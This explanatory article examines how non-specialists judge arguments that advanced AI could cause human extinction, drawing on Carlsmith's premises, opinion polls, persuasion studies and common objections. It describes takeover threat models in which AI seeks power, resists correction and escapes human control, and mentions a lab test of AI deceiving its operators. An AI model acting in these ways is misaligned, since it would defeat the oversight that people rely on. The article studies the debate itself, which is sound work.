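# How non-specialists assess arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction

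## The argument and the people who judge it

Some researchers, technology executives and public figures believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement on the importance of reducing that risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes them as the three most cited AI researchers in history. Other experts disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence, some experts find it implausible that AI systems will escape human control, some find it likely, and some think the chance is modest but the harm would be severe enough to deserve attention.

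Most people who meet this dispute have no training in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, and have never worked on AI risk. They still vote, and some of them legislate or report the news, with an opinion about it. The argument they have to judge usually goes like this:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals that conflict with human survival.
2. Those systems will be more capable than people in the ways that matter.
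3. They will have the opportunity to use that capability.
4. People will fail to prevent this or to correct it.

So humanity may die out.

The four links (goals, capability, opportunity and control) are one convenient way to divide the argument, and other authors divide it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the chance. Failed control is the outcome in that report, whereas in the list above it is a step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes failures in which AI systems actively undermine control from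 those in which people passively cede it, and adds that someone might release a highly autonomous system on purpose.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in five steps: it is hard to specify what we want from an AI; the AI will probably adopt intermediate goals such as staying in operation; it may improve itself rapidly until it far surpasses human intelligence; it will resist when people try to correct it; and by then it will outwit them. No separate step covers whether the AI would have the opportunity to cause extinction. This version assumes that the AI will be clever enough to find the means, so readers who doubt that cleverness alone can get anyone a laboratory or an army have no specific step to dispute.

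People often leave steps out when they argue. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of those conclusions, the supporting argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims (claims about how one thing brings about another). The 76% figure depends somewhat on the method, because the models filled gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, though two human coders checked the output for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims and rarely over present facts. They therefore disagree partly over the kind of premise that often goes unstated, which is a good reason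 to number the argument's steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a longer version. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and limits every claim to the years before 2070.

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategically aware systems have a model good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

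| Carlsmith's premise | Nearest link |
|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Capability |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Opportunity |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Goals |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage). | Goals and opportunity |
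| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Capability and control |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | None; it is a judgement about the outcome |

The fit is loose. Carlsmith spreads the failure of control over three premises: developers fail to build safe systems (the third), somebody deploys unsafe ones anyway (the fourth), and society fails to contain the damage (the fifth). In his argument, power would help the AI with whatever it is pursuing, an idea known as instrumental convergence, so its goals need not concern human survival. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) contains a similar translation of his premises into simpler claims, with a warning that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

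The term *misaligned* is easy to misread. It describes an AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that trades shares. If it tries to make money but misjudges the market, it is incompetent rather than misaligned. A misaligned AI behaves more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Misalignment alone does not establish the first link, because an AI's goal can differ from the intended one without threatening anyone.

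The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The final step in Swoboda and colleagues' five-step reconstruction assumes a superintelligence, while the first premise of Carlsmith's six-premise version requires only systems that outperform people at some of the tasks that bring power. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can therefore object to the five-step version on that ground, but would need a different objection to Carlsmith's.

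### What follows from the premises

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. People often confuse the two, and say "that doesn't follow" when they mean "I don't believe the second premise".

The four-link argument is not quite valid if its conclusion is that humanity *will* die out. An AI could have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and the ability and chance to act on it, but never do so, perhaps because another goal takes priority. It could also act, meet no effective resistance, and still leave survivors. A valid version has to add that such a system would act and that its action would leave no survivors. All four links must also be true of the same systems, as the word "those" in the second link indicates. A reader who accepts the first link because a chatbot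 behaved strangely, and the second because a chess program is unbeatable, does not yet have a reason to accept the conclusion.

Soundness is harder to settle, because the premises are forecasts about systems that nobody has built. What people can do is say how probable they find each one, and here the order of the links begins to matter. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Carlsmith marks it with a vertical bar, which reads as "given", and states each of his premises after the first on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For the four links, with G for goals, C for capability, O for opportunity and F for the failure of control, the rule is:

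P(G and C and O and F) = P(G) × P(C | G) × P(O | G, C) × P(F | G, C, O)

The last term is the chance that people would fail to control a dangerous AI, assuming it already has conflicting goals, superior capability and the opportunity to act. Someone who pictures today's chatbots might answer that people would simply switch it off, but the chance of failure in the assumed situation may be far higher than that answer suggests. It may also be lower than a pessimist supposes, if the same situation would have put governments on guard years before. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. He also gives each premise a probability and multiplies them, but people can judge the premises without his numbers.

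Rejecting a premise defeats the argument but does not show that its conclusion is false. Carlsmith grants that the catastrophe he describes could happen even if some of his premises are false. For instance, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to build one.

Some routes to disaster don't depend on the first link. Critch and Tsimerman sort events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five classes, according to who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, an AI itself, or nobody. In one of their scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen, and the AI does what its owners want throughout. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have dangerous goals of their own therefore has an answer to the four-link argument, but not to scenarios like this one.

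### "Could", "is likely to" and "will"

Small changes in wording turn the conclusion into a different claim. "AI *could* cause human extinction" requires only a non-negligible chance that all four links hold. "AI *is likely to* cause human extinction" requires that chance to be above one half. "AI *will* cause human extinction" requires that all four links do hold.

The gap between "AI could cause extinction" and "AI is likely to cause extinction" is wider than it looks. Suppose someone gives each of the argument's four steps a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is about 41%, so this person should not call extinction likely, despite finding every step likely. Expert estimates show the same gap. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that groups such as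 AI researchers and forecasters frequently give median estimates such as 0.4% to 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disempowerment. These estimates support the claim that AI could cause extinction but contradict the claim that it is likely to.

Supporters and critics both exploit the gap between saying that AI could cause human extinction and saying that it will. A supporter can defend the first claim, which is easy, and then talk as if the second had been proved. A critic can show that extinction is not inevitable, which does not refute the claim that it could happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the claims separate by treating their scenarios as conditional, and they decline to give any probability of extinction. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) assesses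 an argument closely related to the four links and calls it "suggestive but not watertight". That is a serious weakness in an argument that AI will cause extinction, but a mild one in an argument that it could.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The outcome also needs defining. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Extinction is the narrower claim, so it is harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki separate it from irreversible civilisational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live in material comfort but have no say over where civilisation goes. Human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, survival and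 adaptation would fail everywhere, which isn't necessary when arguing that it could cause disempowerment.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such incidents, notes that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI disempowering people, whether or not they go extinct. He mentions extinction as one way an AI might disempower people, and notes that it might also rely heavily on peaceful means such as selling useful goods and services. His sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Whether this premise needs defending depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Under the definition above, the premise is automatically true because the loss of power is itself the catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential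 catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under Ord's definition, someone could accept the first five premises and deny the sixth by arguing that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

Writers on both sides use these words loosely. Swoboda and colleagues find that critics use "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and that Bengio, a prominent supporter, uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as apparent synonyms. They propose treating existential risk as primarily the risk of extinction, because the public debate mostly concerns extinction. That definition suits the public debate but fits Carlsmith's 2021 report badly. Readers who took his conclusion to be about extinction would think he claimed more than he did, and a non-specialist who says "I don't believe AI will kill everyone" may agree with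 him completely.

### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist is someone without training in machine learning or in research on AI risk. Surgeons, judges and civil engineers count as non-specialists, however expert they are in their own work. Studies of opinion about AI risk often include two groups that only partly fit this definition.

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems learn and where they tend to break, which bears directly on the first two links. Many of them have never studied the arguments about extinction. The other two links depend on how a pathogen spreads, how armies and power grids work, and how quickly governments react to a warning, and a machine-learning researcher's training covers little of this. On those questions the researcher may be as much a layperson as the surgeon, although the surgeon knows something about pathogens. A survey of such researchers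 therefore mixes expert judgement on some links with lay judgement on others, and a single overall probability does not separate the two.

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions. Most have no background in machine learning, so they are non-specialists by training. They are more practised than ordinary survey respondents at estimating probabilities and revising them, so their answers are better evidence of what careful outsiders conclude after study than of what the public thinks. However, their record is on questions that resolve soon, and the argument about extinction may take decades to settle. AI Impacts counts forecasting experts and AI researchers among the people best placed to judge the risk, but says that, to its knowledge, none of the groups it lists has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than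 five years ahead.

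## What people say when asked, and when shown the arguments

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A few weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported that 73% were concerned about AI and human survival. The two polls asked very different questions, which probably explains much of the forty-point gap. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", and its 73% includes the 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks extinction is improbable could be somewhat concerned that it might happen without calling the risk high.

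Three more American polls worded the question differently. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey by Politico and the research firm Public First that asked people to rate the risk that AI destroys humanity. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*.

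| Poll | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant or moderate risk of doing so | 63% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
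| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | US adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Stricter wordings mostly produce smaller shares. The dates seem to matter less, since the 53% is the oldest figure in the table and the 33% is the newest. Wording doesn't explain everything, because the 53% and the 27% both come from people who called the outcome likely, yet one figure is about twice the other. YouGov's respondents could choose "somewhat likely", a weaker claim than "likely", and *The Argument* polled registered voters rather than all adults. It is unclear whether these differences are enough to explain the gap.

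Even within one poll, the headline figure depends on which answers are combined. In Politico's survey, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw no threat, according to a Russian news report on the poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines the top three answers. Combining only the top two would have given 37%, and counting everyone who saw any risk would have given 78%.

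Polls like these also don't show which danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The four-link argument concerns AI systems with goals of their own, so many of the people in the 73% may be worried about something else. People can have both fears, though, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same of AI destroying humanity. At least one respondent in ten therefore thought that people would probably lose control of AI, which is close to the fourth link, but not that AI would probably destroy humanity.

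Naming AI may by itself raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In an older survey of 20,810 American adults, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When another YouGov survey gave the cause only as "a technology", 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that a technology will, and the second share should be at least as large as the first. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but people may also find it easier to worry about a danger that is named.

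Extinction from AI ranks low when people can compare it with other dangers. In YouGov's polling on AI and the human race, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In the ABC poll, extinction came last of the five risks, well behind AI hacking into secure computer systems (73% saw a high risk) and eliminating many jobs (65%).

### Agreeing that it should be a priority

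Americans gave similar answers in 2023, before most of the recent warnings. In May of that year, 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In July, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (wording quoted in Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

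Voters weren't shown an argument, so the 70% figure is poor evidence of how they judge it. The statement also takes the risk for granted and is about what to do, and a sensible answer depends on how bad extinction would be as well as how probable it is. Someone can agree while putting the chance at one in a hundred, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, or disagree while putting it at nine in ten because they think prevention is hopeless.

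Kestin and Soares put the same statement to an audience at Harvard University, and the answers show that people judge the priority of the risk separately from its likelihood. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority, while 43% put the risk itself below 40%, so at least 36% held both views. *The Argument*'s voters showed the opposite pattern. Although 27% thought extinction likely, Jain reports that only 6% named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high.

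Agreement with the statement also varies widely between groups. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association in which about 40% of 273 students agreed, 30 percentage points below the national figure for the same wording.

### Ten arguments and one about music

Polls record what people think before they are shown any arguments. AI Impacts, the research group whose list of arguments for existential risk appeared in the previous section, showed people the arguments. Its researchers wanted to know whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round.

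Each participant first estimated how likely it was that, if humanity develops very advanced AI, this "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". That outcome is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction, and the probability applies only if somebody builds the technology. The participant then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments from the AI Impacts list, and the eleventh was a control, included for comparison because it should have no effect.

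| Argument | Its main idea | Effect on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic | Among the largest increases |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies | Among the largest increases |
| Speed | Change comes too fast for people to steer it | Among the largest increases |
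| Second species | People dominate other animals through their abilities, and AI may come to dominate people in the same way | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and are good at it | Middle |
| Inferiority | AI makes better decisions than people, who gradually hand over control | Middle |
| Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work inside | Low |
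| Large impacts | Anything that changes the world so much carries large risks | Low |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition leads to results that nobody wants | Low |
| Control text | AI may contribute substantially to music production | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts take the risk seriously | Bottom |

The first answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A minority of high answers must have pulled the average up, because if half the participants said 11% or less, the other half averaged at least 37%. In the Yahoo poll, more than half of the respondents called the destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely, yet half of AI Impacts' participants gave 11% or less to a broader outcome. Differences between the samples may fully explain the gap, or "somewhat likely" may mean a probability far below one half to many people.

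People's answers depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number into a text box, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. The button users gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who co-ran the survey, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often, both up and down, and AI Impacts' explanation is that it is hard to hit the same number again without remembering it. If so, some of these changes were accidental. It is unclear why button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, since a button user has to pick a different range before any change shows up.

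In the main round, 20% of participants raised their probability estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least as uneven as 20% to 15% would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of the 40 people who saw them lowered their probability estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in eighty. Many of those who lowered their estimates had said they found the argument fairly compelling, which baffled the researchers until they suspected that the counterarguments were responsible. Later results fit that explanation, because estimates rose overall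 in the rounds without counterarguments. But the group was small, and AI Impacts compared different rounds rather than dividing one group at random. If the explanation is right, a list of objections was enough to outweigh the argument above it. A reader commenting under the post called this embarrassing for humans and suggested printing a reply to each objection to see whether estimates would then rise.

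The control text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Participants still rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, although the differences were small, with all the average ratings between 2 and 3. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But some participants may have taken "compelling" to mean "believable", and it is believable that AI will make a lot of music. The text ranked only third from bottom at raising participants' probability estimates, roughly where an irrelevant text should rank, although two of the real arguments ranked lower.

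Among the real arguments, those about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, followed by those about dangerous new agents. This middle group includes "Competent non-aligned agents", the closest relative of the four-link argument. The ranking is only weak evidence that the public finds the usual argument less convincing than some of its rivals, because a few different answers could reorder it. With 500 people divided among eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers. On average, nine of those readers would have raised their probability and seven would have lowered it.

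Expert opinion came last, which surprised AI Impacts because people constantly use it in public to justify concern about the risk. Another commenter on the post suggested an explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own answers averaged 24%. Anyone who trusted experts more than their own guess therefore had a good reason to lower it. Ranking arguments by how much they raise people's probabilities would count an argument as a failure even when readers lowered their probability because they accepted it.

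Some answers are harder to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. It is best used as a source of questions for a larger study, especially about counterarguments and answer formats.

### An evening at Harvard

AI Impacts' participants read one short text, whereas Kestin and Soares studied people who spent about an hour with the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align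 because they learn from human writing. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

In identical surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven labelled ranges, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. The average for this group, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

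| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One attendee, who had heard nothing about the subject before, is not in the table.)

The downward shift among the ten self-described experts amounts to two people. The pattern is clearer among everyone else. The less they knew beforehand, the more their estimates rose. Someone sympathetic to Soares could say that newcomers moved most because the argument was new to them, while a sceptic could say that they knew too little to spot its weak points, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

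Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who hardly knew them. This is odd, because if hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the well-informed should have started higher. The effect may wear off, or people who keep reading may come across good objections. Newcomers who chose to spend an evening on this subject may also have leaned towards Soares's view already, which would have hidden the difference. And attendees rated their earlier familiarity only at the end, when an hour of new material may have made their previous knowledge seem smaller than it was.

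Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people with a little familiarity, it rose by 0.8. The share who felt very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares say this is consistent with people updating their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. That is true, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument would also leave an audience more confident. A careful listener might even be less sure after a first hour on a disputed subject.

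The study's most obvious weakness is self-selection. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and its starting median was in the 40–60% range, far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted the question. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those have no matching answer to the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results from the remaining 89 overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the risk of bias from non-response, and the social pressure people may feel to report a higher risk after a talk that argues for one. The polling was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but can't remove it.

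The study had no control group, which the paper does not discuss, so nobody knows how many attendees would have picked a different range an hour later anyway. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. These problems don't make the reported figures wrong, but a study by people with no stake in the answer would be stronger evidence.

The objections did not lower estimates at Harvard, though they seem to have done so in AI Impacts' survey, possibly because Soares was there to answer them, whereas AI Impacts printed objections without replies. The side that speaks last may have a considerable advantage. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

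### Messages that move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The 1,063 respondents each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages instead of rating them all highly. Each respondent saw a given message about three times on average, which is enough to rank the messages.

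Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, with children also near the top. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though the youngest adults (18 to 24) placed it fourth. A single message could change a theme's average considerably. For example, an unpopular one about an AI therapist that left its user unsure of what was real lowered the average for mental health.

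Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why messages about existential risk did poorly. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also say that logical analysis supports the existential risk, so on their account the argument is sound but people are unable to take it in. Their test can't establish this, because the extinction messages would rank the same if respondents found the claim unconvincing, or if they accepted it but doubted that a petition would help.

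The method also only ranks themes against each other, so a theme can finish last and still move many people. And someone might accept all four links but still be more willing to call a representative about their children. The ranking is useful to campaigners deciding what to put on a leaflet, but it has little bearing on whether people think the argument that AI could cause extinction is a good one, because no respondent had to judge whether any message was true.

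There is evidence that the risk of extinction from AI matters little to people as a political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues report a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem.

### What a changed answer can show

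Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20% before reading an argument and 30% afterwards. The argument may have persuaded them. They may instead have tried to repeat their first answer and set the slider in a slightly different place, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Or they may have had no settled opinion, and would have given two different numbers even without reading anything in between.

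A control group is the usual way to separate these. Some people, chosen at random, read the argument while others read something irrelevant, and both groups answer twice in the same format. The estimate is then:

effect of the argument = average change among its readers − average change among the control group

Slips and wavering should affect both groups about equally, so they cancel out on average. Social pressure cancels out only if the control group has the same reason to feel it. AI Impacts gave its control group such a reason by introducing the music text as an argument about a threat to humanity, but only about 45 people in the main round would have read that text. The Harvard study supplies only the first of the two averages in the formula.

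That number is too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. If people's changes typically varied by about ten points around their average, the average change among 45 people would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, larger than the 1.3-point rise that AI Impacts was trying to explain. A study would need more than 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.3 points. The ten points are an assumption, but 45 people would be enough only if changes varied far less than that.

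Even in a larger study, participants who answer a second time within minutes may remember their first answer and stick to it to seem consistent, or change it because they take the repeated question as a hint that they should. Researchers could instead ask some people only once, after they read the argument, and compare them with others who answer once without reading it. They could also ask again a month later to see whether the change had lasted. The Harvard figures give some reason to doubt that it would.

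Even a large, careful experiment of this kind would measure persuasion, and a bad argument can be more persuasive than a good one. To find out how well non-specialists judge arguments, researchers would have to give them texts whose quality is known in advance. They might show half the participants a valid version of the four-link argument and the other half a version with a step missing, then check whether readers noticed. The music text was a crude attempt at this. Researchers could also ask for a probability for each link, since a single overall estimate wouldn't show why someone changed their mind. If two participants both drop from 20% to 10%, one may doubt that an AI could get hold of a weapon, while the other may expect governments to step in.

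## Which objections engage the argument and which do not

People may reject the argument that AI could cause human extinction because they have found a fault in it, because they distrust those who make it, or because they think it takes attention from something more urgent. All of these objections can be reasonable, but many of them have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

### How an objection can count

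The most direct objection denies a premise. For example, someone might say that AI systems will never plan well enough to outwit a government. If they are right, the premise about AI's capability is false and the argument fails. Other objections grant the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, perhaps because a dangerous AI might leave survivors. Supporters can respond by adding a premise, but they then have to defend it.

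More often, an objection weakens the support for a premise. Nobody can prove any of the four links, so supporters offer evidence that makes them more probable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. New information can overturn the conclusion even if all the old evidence was accurate.

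The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways an objection can defeat an argument. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion in this case, which leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason for believing Herbert, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

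Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system tried to deceive its operators in a laboratory test, and a reader raises her probability for the goals link from 20% to 40%. She then learns that the researchers had instructed the system to be deceptive. This undercuts the evidence, so she should go back to about 20%. To go lower, she would need a rebutting defeater, such as evidence that systems trained in the ordinary way reliably keep the goals their makers intended. People on both sides of a dispute can make the mistake of treating the exposure of bad evidence as proof of the opposite.

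Simon's remark is also an attack on the speaker, and it works because Herbert's word was the only evidence. If Herbert had brought a black swan with him, his incompetence wouldn't matter. Similarly, doubts about an AI executive's honesty weaken a belief that rests on that executive's word, but they don't weaken an argument whose steps other people can check.

Complaints about tone, or about the consequences of discussing the subject, engage less with the argument. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The editors called the warnings "fearmongering" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They may be right about the firms, but the warnings could still be true even if they are shrill and help those firms make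 money.

### Eight everyday objections

| Objection | Link it touches | What it needs in order to count against a link |
|---|---|---|
| "It's science fiction." | None | A premise that comes from the stories and has no other support |
| "It only predicts words." | Capability | A reason why systems trained this way can't plan or act effectively, and why later systems will have the same limit |
| "A truly intelligent AI would know that killing is wrong." | Goals | A reason why an AI that knows what people value would also act on it |
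| "It needs us to keep the power on." | Opportunity | A reason why it would go on needing people |
| "Just unplug it." | Control | Grounds for thinking that people would notice in time, agree to act, and be able to reach every copy |
| "Companies say this for publicity." | None | A link for which the companies' word is the only evidence |
| "The real danger is people misusing AI." | None | A reason why an AI would do serious harm only if someone wanted it to (this would count against the goals link) |
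| "Present harms matter more." | None | A reason why dealing with present harms would also break one of the links |

The table shows only what each objection would have to establish. An objection can address a link in the argument and still be wrong, and others can be worth making even though they don't address any link.

"It only predicts words" fairly summarizes how language models, the systems behind chatbots, do most of their learning. To work as an objection, it also needs a claim about what this kind of learning can't produce. A program that could reliably predict a grandmaster's next move in any position could play chess as well as the grandmaster by making the moves it predicted, so "only predicts" doesn't by itself set a low limit on ability. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the biggest misconception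 was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking exclusively about language models. Another wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", which is much closer to the missing claim. If supported, it would count against the capability link for systems of the present kind, but other approaches might succeed.

The complaint about science fiction has some basis. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the dominant stories about AI come from science-fiction writers' imaginations and have little to do with the state of the technology. One said that thought experiments in popular books make some dangers very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there. This gives anyone who believes in the risk because they can picture it vividly a good reason not to treat that vividness as evidence, but it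 doesn't affect someone who has other reasons. Events that appear in fiction can also happen later, as with the journey to the Moon that Jules Verne wrote about a century before anyone went.

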